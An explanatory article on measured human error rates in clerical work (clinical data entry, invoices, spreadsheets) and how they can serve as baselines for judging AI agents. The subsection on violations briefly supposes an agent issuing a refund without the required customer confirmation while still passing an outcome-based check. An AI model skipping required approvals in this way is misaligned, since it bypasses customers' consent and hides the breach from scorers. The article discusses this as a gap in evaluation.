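# Human error rates in clerical work as a standard for judging AI agents

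## What a clerical error rate counts

A clerical error rate is the share of items in a piece of office work, such as characters typed, forms filled in or bills paid, that are wrong. Researchers, auditors and government departments have measured these rates for decades, mostly to find out how far they could trust a database or a set of accounts. The rates are now also used to judge AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. People give agents the same office work, and anyone deciding whether an agent is good enough tends to ask how often a person would have got it wrong. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on a specified task, used for comparison with an AI system.

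A supplier of office paper sends a company an invoice for £1,250, and the company could give the job of paying it to a clerk or an AI agent. Either one has to find the supplier in the accounting system, copy across about twenty values (invoice number, date, tax, total, bank details and so on), check that someone ordered the paper and that it arrived, choose the account to charge, get a manager's approval and send the money. Both can make mistakes at any of these steps. They can type £12,500 instead of £1,250, pick the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, enter an invoice that a colleague entered last week, or pay before the manager has approved. "An error rate of 1%" for this job could refer to almost any of these mistakes.

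### The unit of count

An error rate is a share of something, which is called the unit of count. Suppose a company handles 1,000 invoices, each with 20 fields of 8 characters, and pays £1,000 on an average invoice. An error rate of 1% could then mean at least four things: 1% of the invoices, of the fields, of the characters or of the money paid.

| 1% of what | Errors in the batch | Invoices affected |
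|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 1,600 wrong characters | about 800, if errors fall independently |
| Fields | 200 wrong fields | about 182, if errors fall independently |
| Invoices | 10 wrong invoices | 10 |
| Pounds paid | £10,000 wrongly paid | anywhere from 1 to 1,000 |

The range in the last row is so wide because £10,000 could be one large invoice paid to the wrong company, or a £10 overpayment on every invoice in the batch.

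All of these units are in real use. *Commercial Pay*, a US government page on payments to defense contractors, counts by money: it gives a payment accuracy rate of 99.4% on about $225 billion paid in fiscal year 2025. The other 0.6% is well over a billion dollars, and the percentage gives no hint of how many payments that was. (Some caution is in order, since the DoW Inspector General (2026), who audits the Department of War, faulted the department for failing to publish reliable data on improper payments.)

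Even when the unit is fixed, different counting rules can change the error rate by a factor of two or more for the same typing. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as the number of errors divided by the number of values inspected, but studies differ in how they count both. One study counts a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while another allows a window of several days. Some leave empty fields out of the denominator, and some count a value again in each place the software copies it to.

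### From fields to invoices

The jump from 1% of fields to 18% of invoices follows from a short formula. If each field has a probability p of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − p of being right. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely, all n fields are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

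1 − (1 − p)^n.

A realistic value for p is 0.29%, the pooled error rate that Garza and colleagues found for one person typing from a structured form into a clinical research database. With n = 20, the formula gives 1 − 0.9971^20, or about 5.6%, so a clerk with this error rate produces a faulty invoice roughly one time in eighteen.

People underestimate how fast the chance of at least one error grows with the number of items. Panko (2008) writes in *Thinking is Bad*, a paper on spreadsheet errors, that many people who hear of a 5% error rate per formula put the chance of an error somewhere in the whole spreadsheet at 15% or 20%. At that rate, the chance is 40% with ten formulas and above 99% with a hundred.

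The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Human error* (2000) that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people. On invoices, a blurred scan or an unfamiliar layout would probably spoil several fields at once. Errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called correlated errors. At 0.29% per field, 1,000 invoices contain about 58 wrong fields, however these are spread. If no two fall on the same invoice, 58 invoices are faulty, or 5.8%. If every field is wrong on a few invoices and none are wrong elsewhere, only about 3 invoices are faulty. The formula's 5.6% is near the top of that range, so it is probably too high for a real office with the same error rate per field.

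Error rates also can't be converted freely between units when the figures come from different people. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) had 168,960 online volunteers copy fifteen sentences each. The volunteers left 1.17% of characters wrong on average. At that rate, the formula gives errors in 9% of eight-character fields, some thirty times the clinical figure. Several differences probably explain the gap. The volunteers were mostly teenagers and young adults testing their typing speed, with no consequences for mistakes. Many fields on a clinical form are presumably shorter than eight characters, and some of the clinical systems checked values as people typed.

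### Before and after checking

The raw error rate is the share of units that are wrong when the worker finishes. The residual error rate is the share still wrong after all checks and corrections. A company that pays invoices cares mostly about residual errors, because those reach the supplier and the bank. Someone choosing between a clerk and an agent for the typing step also needs the raw rate.

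Workers also correct some of their own errors before they finish, so a "raw" error rate could be measured before or after those corrections. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2003), in *Metrics for Text Entry Research*, separate the errors a typist fixed from those left in the text. In their worked example, a typist gets 14 characters right, omits one letter, adds a stray letter that stays, and types another stray letter but deletes it. The 3 errors and 14 correct characters give a total error rate of 17.6% (3/17), made up of 11.8% uncorrected and 5.9% corrected. Only the uncorrected part counts towards the raw error rate as defined here. The 1.17% from Dhakal and colleagues also excludes errors that their volunteers corrected, and 6.3% of all keypresses in that study were on the backspace or delete key.

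How many errors remain after checking depends on how many the checker catches. Panko reports that proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". A wrong digit in an amount seems more like a real-word error, since £1,520 is as plausible as £1,250. If a second clerk catches 70% of the faulty invoices, about 17 of the 56 in every 1,000 remain, which reduces the raw error rate of 5.6% to a residual rate of 1.7%.

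A third clerk with the same skill should cut the 17 to 5, again assuming independence, this time between checkers. Reason compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move; harm gets through when holes in several slices line up. If the second clerk missed an error because the scan was illegible, the third is likely to miss it too, because both work from the same scan.

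Every one of these counts needs a reference answer that the scorer treats as correct. For a typed field, it may be the paper form. Garza and colleagues point out that without a trustworthy standard, two records that differ reveal only a discrepancy, because nobody can tell which is wrong. Two clerks who agree may also both be wrong.

Tests of AI agents usually build the reference answer in advance. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave agents customer-service requests from a simulated shop and a simulated airline, then compared the database after each conversation with the one that correct handling would have produced. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test built on business workflows, the agent must produce exactly the required side effects and no incorrect extra ones. An agent that pays the paper supplier correctly but also overwrites the supplier's address fails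 by that standard, although an accounts department that samples only payment amounts would have passed it.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

Two workers with the same error rate may make different kinds of errors. Reason's classification of errors, which many safety specialists use, starts from what the person meant to do.

- A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly. The clerk reads £1,250, means to type £1,250, and types £12,500.
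- A mistake is a wrong intention carried out as planned. The clerk believes that this supplier charges no tax, and carefully enters the invoice without it.
- A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. The manager is on holiday, the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, and the clerk pays without the approval that company rules require.

Slips happen in routine work. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, where a person sets out to do one thing and does something more familiar instead. A clerk who charges a supplier's invoices to stationery every month may do so again when the supplier delivers a desk. Mistakes often come from applying a good rule where it does not fit. The companion chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*,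 describes most violations as deliberate but not malevolent, and puts much of the blame on procedures that make the job slow or impossible if followed to the letter.

The residual rate depends on the kind of error, because checkers catch slips more often than mistakes. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason calls mistakes much harder to detect, because the right plan is not always obvious and people may dispute what it was even after someone raises the question. Panko's rough figures for spreadsheets show a similar difference, with detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips and 40% to 60% for wrong formulas. If the 56 faulty invoices all contain slips and the checker catches 90% of them, about 6 remain. With the same raw rate, 28 remain if the errors are all mistakes and the checker catches half.

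An error count can miss violations. The clerk who skipped the approval paid the right sum to the right supplier, so comparing the ledger with a reference answer reveals no error. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring has this gap, since an agent could issue a refund without the customer confirmation that the rules require and still leave the database in the correct final state.

Errors are hard to sort into the three kinds after the fact. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that some don't fit a single category. If an invoice is recorded under the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers, the clerk may have picked the wrong line by accident or may have thought the two were the same firm, and the ledger would look the same in both cases. Panko makes a similar objection to applying the scheme to finished spreadsheets, because its designers meant it for observing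 people at work.

### Repeated attempts

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because the underlying model generates its output partly at random. Testers therefore often run each task several times and summarise the results with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed.

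Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work like programming, where an automatic test can pick out the one good attempt. It suits the paper invoice badly, because each attempt at a payment is another payment. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k and pass^k is q^k. With q = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is practically 100%, but pass^8 is only about 43%.

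That 43% holds for a single task on which the agent is right 90% of the time. An agent that averages 90% over many tasks can have a higher pass^8. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Most real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model long since overtaken, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was about 25%, so the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. This is somewhat good news for employers, who can keep an agent away from invoices it reliably gets wrong, provided they can recognise them.

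Success and error rates measured over a small number of runs are unreliable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the success rate on first attempts, too often from a single run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows formally that success in every observed run does not establish a true success rate of 100%. An agent with a true rate of 90% has about a 12% chance of completing twenty runs without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to a clerk whose supervisor checks twenty invoices and finds no errors.

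Pass^k has no close human equivalent, because a clerk asked to enter the same invoice eight times will remember it by the third. Human error rates instead come from many different items, usually done once each and often by many different people.

### What a comparison has to settle

If an agent now enters the company's invoices and gets 2% of them wrong, it looks like a clear improvement on the lone clerk, at 5.6%, but it is slightly worse than the clerk and the checker together, at 1.7%. If the company dismissed the checker when it bought the agent, it should have compared the agent with the two of them together. So the first question for each kind of office work is which human figure to use, which depends on whose work is measured, in what unit, and before or after which checks.

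The second question is whether matching that figure is enough. An agent and a clerk who each get 2% of invoices wrong may make errors on different invoices, misdirect different amounts of money, and differ in whether anyone notices the errors before the money is sent.

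## Data-entry clerks in clinical research

Clinical trial researchers have published measurements of clerical error since at least 1978. A trial's result may depend on a small difference between two groups of patients, and enough wrong values in the database can hide that difference. For most of the period since 1978, a nurse or research assistant copied values from a patient's chart onto a paper form, and a clerk typed them into a computer.

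Garza and colleagues, whose review appeared in its journal version in 2025, pulled these measurements together. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for papers with enough detail to divide the number of wrong fields by the number inspected. They found 93, published between 1978 and 2008, and pooled the rates for four methods of getting data into a database. (Double entry in this sense has nothing to do with double-entry bookkeeping.)

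| Method | What happens | Pooled share of fields wrong | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | Someone reads a document, such as a medical chart, and decides which values to copy from it | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 0.70% to 27.84% |
| Optical scanning | Software reads ticks or characters from a paper form | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 0.02% to 3.58% |
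| Single entry | One person types a form into the database | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 0.04% to 6.50% |
| Double entry | Two people type the same form independently, and a third resolves the differences | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 0.04% to 0.33% |

The individual rates range from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, even after the reviewers dropped nine outliers. The narrow interval around 0.29% therefore describes the average of many offices, and any one office that uses single entry could have an error rate several times higher or lower.

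The evidence is weak in some respects. All but eight of the papers report the rate at one place with no comparison group, often as an aside in a paper about something else. Garza and colleagues suspect that the true rates are higher, because published reports tend to give low rates and to use counting rules that make rates look low. But their review stops at 2008, before most trials moved to web-based forms that flag an implausible value as someone types it. Garza and colleagues expect that these checks have reduced abstraction errors in particular.

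The review also includes a small, incidental test of record abstraction. One member of the team, a specialist familiar with the subject, copied the error figures from all the published papers and repeated a tenth of them at least a year later. The reliability score for the two passes was 97% for the number of fields inspected but only 85% for the number of errors.

### Reading and typing

Record abstraction produces about 23 times as many errors per field as single entry. Different rules for counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, but they can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

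The likely explanation is that a typist working from a structured form only has to copy a value from a labelled box, while an abstractor has to find the value first. The patient's chart may hold five blood pressure readings when the form has room for one, or a doctor may have written that the patient "gave up smoking a while back" when the form requires a year. A typist is therefore mostly prone to slips, while an abstractor can also make mistakes, such as choosing the wrong reading. Some of the 6.57% may not strictly be error, since two careful readers of a messy chart can disagree about what belongs on the form.

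Error rates also differ within a single database. In *Error rates in a clinical data repository*, Hong, Yao, Pedersen and colleagues (2013) studied a collection of prostate cancer records as it moved from manual entry to electronic transfer, and used the electronic data to check the manual entries. They found errors in 2.8% of the manually entered fields, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best field to 6.4% for the worst. Text fields had significantly higher error rates than measurements and other numbers. The data came from one spreadsheet and one series of patients, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the rate varied about thirteenfold with the type of field even though the staff and source documents were the same throughout.

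Entering a supplier's paper invoice also mixes two kinds of work. Copying the invoice number is typing, while choosing the account to charge, or working out which of two dates is the due date, is closer to abstraction. A single error rate for "invoice entry" averages over both, so it depends on how many fields of each kind the form has.

*Quantifying data quality for clinical trials using electronic data capture* (2008) reports that auditors of trial databases usually compared the form with the database and counted discrepancies, and rarely went back to the medical record. Most audits therefore did not check abstraction, the step in which staff copy data from the medical record to the form. A trial could pass such an audit with almost no errors even if several per cent of its values differed from the patients' medical records.

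### What double entry catches

In the pooled figures, single entry has about twice the error rate of double entry, but differences in how errors were counted could alone account for a gap that small. Experiments in which people entered the same material by different methods provide better evidence.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to single entry, double entry or visual checking. Each student trained in the assigned method and then entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. The visual checkers made about thirty times as many errors as the double-entry group (2958% more) and were not significantly more accurate than the single-entry group. Errors gave 66% of the visual checkers a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a questionnaire agree with one another. Some of these values were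 off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

That is discouraging for any office that checks data only by having people look over their own entries. But a thirtyfold benefit is probably too much to expect from double entry in general, because the students were beginners and experienced clerks presumably leave fewer errors for a second typist to find.

*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared single entry, double entry and a scanner with recognition software on questionnaires from 200 patients, drawn at random from a Danish study of hip replacements. Nearly all the questions had tick boxes. In 21,608 tick-box fields, single entry left 8 errors, double entry left 1 and the scanner left 1. The difference between single entry and the other two methods was statistically significant, but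 the eight-to-one ratio between single and double entry is not very reliable because it rests on nine errors. Two more errors in double entry would have cut it to less than three to one.

Patients answered one question by writing a number from 0 to 100 for their general health. Of 99 answers, the scanner got 3 wrong, single entry 2 and double entry 1, which is too few errors to rank the methods. The scanner's software referred any answer it could not read to a human operator. This happened for 20% of the handwritten numbers but for at most about 2% of the tick-box questions on any questionnaire. The scanner's error rate is therefore that of a machine and a person working together.

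Double entry leaves far more errors than chance alone would predict. If two clerks each get 0.29% of fields wrong independently, both will be wrong on the same field less than once in 100,000 fields, but the pooled error rate for double entry is 140 in 100,000. Most of these errors must therefore come from something other than coincidence. Bad handwriting is an obvious candidate, since it can lead both clerks to misread a field in the same way.

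Errors can also arise when someone resolves differences between the two sets of entries. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, researchers planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them by double entry, by eye, by reading aloud alone or by reading aloud with a partner. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other methods. But whenever the double-entry students failed, they had made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the original sheet, and sometimes they added a new error. The paper suggests giving the mismatches to a new person, which the definition used by Garza and colleagues already requires.

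Typing a form twice cannot reveal an error that was already on it. If an abstractor copies the wrong blood pressure from the chart, two accurate clerks will both type the wrong number, and their entries will match. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* (Shewade, Vidhubala and colleagues, 2017) gives a rough idea of what double entry misses. It describes a tobacco survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in which typists entered every questionnaire twice and resolved the differences. Afterwards, 138 records, about 0.1% of the people surveyed, still contradicted themselves about current tobacco use, for example by giving "no" for tobacco in general and "yes" for a particular kind. The survey team attributes these contradictions to the interviews. Checking for contradictions cannot detect wrong answers that are consistent with the rest of the record.

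Researchers have long disputed whether double entry is worth the cost of a second typist. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) notes that nobody had settled how to measure the cost or the benefit, and proposes retyping only a sample of records. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, a study of some 730,000 entries from a survey, calls such control an avoidable cost. However, one of its main questions was whether checking makes a data manager more careful later, which is separate from whether it finds errors. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry removed errors from every dataset in four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, but had only a limited effect on the estimated infection rates or the conclusions about the drug.

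After a year of double entry, the managers of a pneumococcal vaccine trial in the Philippines considered stopping it because the errors they were finding were so minor. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that they kept it. Certain forms had high error rates, including the form for serious adverse events.

These findings are compatible if the value of double entry depends on how the data are used. An infection rate averages over hundreds or thousands of people, so a few scattered typos usually have little effect on it. But in an accounts department, one wrong digit in a supplier's bank details affects the whole payment.

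### The same method in different offices

Error rates differ greatly from place to place, even when the method, forms and software are the same. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study at four sites, two in Mali and one each in Senegal and The Gambia. At every site, two clerks independently typed the same kinds of paper form into the same system, which reported each disagreement. The Tamil Nadu survey allows a similar comparison between a short form and a long one. So does *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index*, a survey of care-home staff in British Columbia for which thirteen volunteers typed in the questionnaires.

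| Data | Values in error | Records with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangassa, Mali | 1.54% | 44.2% |
| Dioro, Mali | 2.12% | 44.2% |
| Gambissara, The Gambia | 0.015% | 7.9% |
| Madina Fall, Senegal | 0.027% | 16.6% |
| Tamil Nadu, household form (17 fields) | 0.5% | 4% |
| Tamil Nadu, individual form (160 fields) | 0.7% | 24% |
| Hip protector survey | 1.02% | 83.7% |

All these errors are differences between two typings of the same form, counted before anyone corrected them. Either typist could have been at fault, so each typist's own rate should be roughly half the figure in the middle column. Clerks at the four West African sites disagreed on 0.84% of 5.5 million values, which suggests about 0.4% per clerk, not far from the pooled rate for single entry.

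The share of records with an error is always much higher than the share of values with an error, as the compounding formula predicts. But the hip protector survey has a lower error rate per value than Dioro and still has nearly twice the share of faulty records.

Errors at the two Malian sites were concentrated in some participants' records. In Dioro, 678 participants' records contained 22,479 errors, about 33 each, while the other 855 participants' records had none. If the errors had occurred independently, nearly every participant's record would have had some. In Madina Fall, 311 participants' records contained 400 errors, which looks much more like ordinary scattered typos. Shaffer and colleagues don't explain the concentration. One clerk may have skipped pages, or misunderstood how to code an answer and repeated the mistake down the form. If so, the roughly 140-fold difference between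 Dioro and Gambissara has little to do with how well people type, and a short briefing might have removed most of it.

After correction, Shaffer and colleagues give a final error rate of 0% at all four sites, but this means only that no disagreements remained.

The ten typists in the Tamil Nadu survey all worked at one location, so differences in equipment or management can't explain much of the variation in error rates. The share of individual records with an error ranged from 0% in one district to 64% in Ariyalur. Ariyalur's records were also the slowest to enter, with a median of 196 seconds to enter an individual form twice, compared with 86 seconds for the whole survey, so rushing is an unlikely explanation. Illegible forms could explain the result, and so could inexperience if the Ariyalur forms were entered early. In the Philippine trial, error rates took six to seven months to stabilize,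 longer than the four months that all of the Tamil Nadu data entry took.

Cancer databases vary at least as much. Hong and colleagues cite error rates of almost 27% in some fields.

### The "1% to 4%" figure

Companies that sell document software often give a much simpler answer. A typical example, DigiParser's *Manual Data Entry Error Rate* (2026), puts the human error rate at 1% to 4% of fields, "even for trained staff", and says it can reach 18% to 40% under pressure. DigiParser lists five sources, all pages by other companies in the same business, and names no study that measured either range. It attributes the higher range to "some research" cited by one of those companies.

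The nearest thing to support in the research literature is a University of Washington paper, *Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing* (Mays and Mathias, 2019). In 60 clinics, blood glucose meters sent readings to patients' electronic records automatically, but a nurse or medical assistant also had to type in each reading for billing. The researchers compared 6,930 typed values with the automatically recorded ones and found that 3.7% were wrong, or 3.2% excluding entries whose only error was a stray character. In 0.5% of cases the typed value was off by more than a fifth, as when a reading of 132 was entered as 13.

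This careful measurement of real work falls within the vendors' range, but clinical staff, not data-entry clerks, did the typing. They knew that the correct value would appear in the record anyway, and the software accepted letters in a field meant for numbers. Their error rate for one short number was more than ten times the pooled rate for single entry.

Mays and Mathias also review older studies and conclude that most found rates in the "low single-digit percentages", which sounds close to 1% to 4%. But the studies counted different things. One laboratory had clerical errors in 1.14% of its test results, and another had an error rate of 3% to 5%. In a third, 0.83% of keystrokes were wrong, which would put an error in about 6% of eight-character fields. A database of baptismal records had an error rate of 4.2%.

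The list also includes a single-entry error rate of 2.02% from Paulsen and colleagues. That rate comes from two errors in 99 handwritten health scores, and its confidence interval runs from 0.25% to 7.11%. In the same study, single entry produced errors in 8 of 4,776 tick-box questions, or 0.17%. The rate for those eight errors is 0.04% if they are divided by the number of boxes and 2.0% if they are divided by the number of questionnaires.

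People in some workplaces do get 1% to 4% of values wrong, but neither review supports that range as the normal rate for trained staff who type from forms. The range falls between the two pooled rates that might apply, with its bottom about three times the rate for single entry and its top well below the rate for record abstraction. A job that mixes typing with interpretation could easily have an error rate between those two, and entering invoices may be such a job. But DigiParser does not make that argument, so its figure would be right for a particular office only by coincidence.

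The choice of human error rate matters a good deal to a buyer. DigiParser's chart for invoices gives error rates of 0.05% for automated systems and 3.5% for people, with the human figure labelled "upper bound". At 3.5% per field, about half of all twenty-field invoices would contain an error, compared with one in eighteen at the pooled rate for single entry.

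## Company books: errors found in spreadsheets and ledgers

The amounts on an invoice end up in the company's ledger, its permanent record of purchases, sales and money owed. Many also pass through spreadsheets that the accounts staff build to forecast payments or divide a bill among departments. Error rates for spreadsheets come mostly from experiments and from researchers' checks of finished files, while those for ledgers come from auditors.

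### Building a spreadsheet

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has run many of the spreadsheet experiments and has several times pooled results from other researchers. In a typical experiment, participants read a paragraph about a small company that sells cookers to restaurants, then use it to forecast the company's income over two years. The paragraph gives the price, wages, rent and tax rate, and only one set of totals is right, so the experimenters can find every error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone.

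Researchers nearly always count an error only in the cell where it starts. If someone types the wrong tax rate, every later figure for profit after tax is wrong too, but this counts as one error. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error is much higher than the share of cells with errors, for the same reason as with fields and invoices. Panko (2000) reports in *Spreadsheet Errors* that 51% of 1,170 spreadsheets built in experiments had at least one error, though most were only 25 to 50 cells long. The share ranged from 24% to 86% depending on the task and the people building the spreadsheets.

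Experience seems to help less than one might expect. In one of these experiments, undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, business graduate students with little spreadsheet experience 2.1%, and graduate students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience 1.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Panko takes this as evidence that everyone makes errors at similar rates. But the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. His later review reports that inexperienced people in many fields make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, which is consistent with the gap in this experiment.

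Typing accounts for a fairly small share of spreadsheet errors. In an experiment by Panko and a colleague, 45% of errors were in logic, such as a wrong formula, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical, including mistyping and pointing to the wrong cell. Building a spreadsheet requires deciding what belongs in it and how the parts fit together, so it is closer to record abstraction than to copying from a form.

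### Do similar tasks have similar error rates?

Panko makes a broader claim, which would be very useful if true, that people make errors at nearly the same rate on tasks of comparable mental difficulty, whatever the field. According to his 2016 review, researchers noticed this in the 1980s. He calls the long-run average the base error rate and puts it at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of code or doing a calculation. Four large collections of software inspections, about 10,000 inspections in all, found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. The 3.9% for spreadsheet cells is slightly above that range.

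If this is right, a company with no data on its own clerks could use the error rate for any task of similar difficulty. The clinical data somewhat support this. Panko gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing, and the pooled rate for single entry, 0.29% of fields, falls inside that range. But online volunteers left 1.17% of characters wrong in a typing test, which is above that range.

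The bigger problem is that the ranges are wide and nobody has a way to measure mental difficulty. A manager who places a task in the right family still doesn't know whether to expect an error rate of 1% or 5% per step. In a job with twenty steps, the chance of at least one error is 18% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher. Base error rates seem good enough to show that a claim of 0.01% for unchecked human judgment is implausible, but too imprecise to serve as a human baseline for a particular job.

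### What the builders expected

People who build spreadsheets greatly underestimate how often their spreadsheets contain errors. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes an experiment in which 80 business students completed the cooker forecast, either alone or in groups of three at one computer, and then estimated the probability that they had made an error.

| | Average estimate of the chance of an error | Spreadsheets with an error |
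|---|---|---|
| Alone (35 people) | 18% | 86% |
| In threes (15 groups) | 13% | 27% |

The groups were better calibrated mainly because they did better work. Their lead is large, but 27% of fifteen groups is only four. When the experimenters showed one class the results and asked who got the forecast right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

The participants were students, none of them majoring in accounting or finance, but Panko's explanation would apply to professionals too. People learn to judge their own accuracy when they get regular, detailed feedback on their errors. Few spreadsheet builders get it, because hardly anyone tests a finished spreadsheet thoroughly. Spreadsheet errors are also easy to miss because they just change a number, whereas a bug in a program often makes it crash. In a second experiment, Panko told some students how many people had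 failed at the task before them, which modestly reduced their overconfidence and errors.

An employer who asks staff how often they make errors will probably get an inaccurate human error rate to compare with an AI agent's.

### How many errors inspectors catch

People who check a spreadsheet cell by cell miss many of its errors. Panko's 2016 review reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which students looked for errors alone, then met in groups of three to pool their findings and search again. Individuals caught 63% of the errors, and the groups caught 83%.

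That gain is useful, but smaller than it would be if the inspectors' misses were independent. Three inspectors who each miss 37% of errors would then all miss the same error only about 5% of the time, whereas the groups missed 17% of errors. Some errors must have been hard for everybody, as in double entry.

In an experiment that Panko cites in the same paper, participants found 56% of errors on average. Certified accountants found slightly more errors than business students did. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors.

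The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reprints results from a study in which 65 people, averaging almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, searched a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. They found 37% of the errors. The same study ran eleven automatic checking tools on the spreadsheet.

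| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Date that fails after the year 1999 | 2% | 36% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Total includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |

People and software were good at catching different errors, so using both would have caught more than either alone. The 32% detection rate for typing errors in data is well below Panko's rough rate for slips in general, probably because a wrong number looks as plausible as a right one.

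Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors people make naturally, because the person who plants them may choose ones that are easy to think of. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used spreadsheets that students had built for an earlier experiment, with the original mistakes left in. New students found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which is close to the rates for planted errors. The two software tools that Aurigemma and Panko tested were "almost useless" on the same spreadsheets. The detection rate for people therefore seems to hold for natural errors too, but the good results for software may have depended on which errors the experimenters planted.

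All of these inspectors knew they were looking for errors, and every error was on the sheet. When the person building a spreadsheet forgets a whole category of cost, no cell contains the mistake, and Panko roughly estimates the detection rate for such omissions at about zero.

### Spreadsheets in use

The experiments involve small spreadsheets that nobody will ever use. For real ones, Panko's 2016 review combines six sets of intensive inspections, mostly by commercial firms, which found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. His 2000 review reports errors in only 24% of 367. The earlier figure is lower largely because it includes 273 spreadsheets examined by British tax inspectors, who reported only errors large enough to require more tax and found them in 11% of those spreadsheets.

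Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, object to treating the laboratory rates as estimates for spreadsheets in use. In the laboratory, one person makes a spreadsheet in one short session. In a company, a team usually develops it over a long period, and people then use it repeatedly, with a chance to notice errors each time. Real spreadsheets could also have higher error rates, since they are larger and people introduce new errors when they change them. Powell and colleagues argue that nobody knows how the two rates compare.

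They also criticize the best-known averages for real spreadsheets. An earlier version of Panko's review gave an error rate of 5.2% of cells, based on 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of those came from one consulting firm, whose auditors had raised "issues" with 6.9% of formulas. An issue is a question for the developer and may not be an error. The auditors also reviewed first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average.

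This criticism seriously weakens the 5.2% figure but barely affects the share of spreadsheets with errors. Without the thirty first drafts, 50 of the 55 spreadsheets (91%) in the six sets in Panko's later table still had errors. Those 55 may not be typical, because a company may be more likely to pay for an inspection when it already suspects a problem.

Powell, Lawson and Baker then inspected 50 working spreadsheets themselves. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), they report errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on what counts as an error. This is a fifth to a half of the laboratory rate. Aurigemma and Panko reply that the team spent too little time, averaging 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, when commercial inspections use three to five people and take about 50 hours per person. If the team caught 60% of errors, like the average inspector in the experiments,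 the true rate would be 1.3% to 3.0%.

Powell's and Panko's results are not very far apart, although they count errors differently. Powell's team counted every cell that an error affected, so a bad formula copied down a hundred rows could count a hundred times, while in Panko's experiments it would normally count once.

For a second study, Powell's team recruited 25 volunteers from five organizations, each with one spreadsheet, and went through every suspected error with the person who had built it. This gives a rare view of how suspicion turns into error:

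- The inspectors raised 381 issues.
- The builders and inspectors agreed that 117 of them were errors.
- Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because the right cell and the wrong cell happened to hold the same value.
- Of the 66 errors whose effect the team could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%.

The largest error was worth over $100 million. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, many more than Panko's 94% would suggest. But the volunteers chose which spreadsheet to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones the builder understood well.

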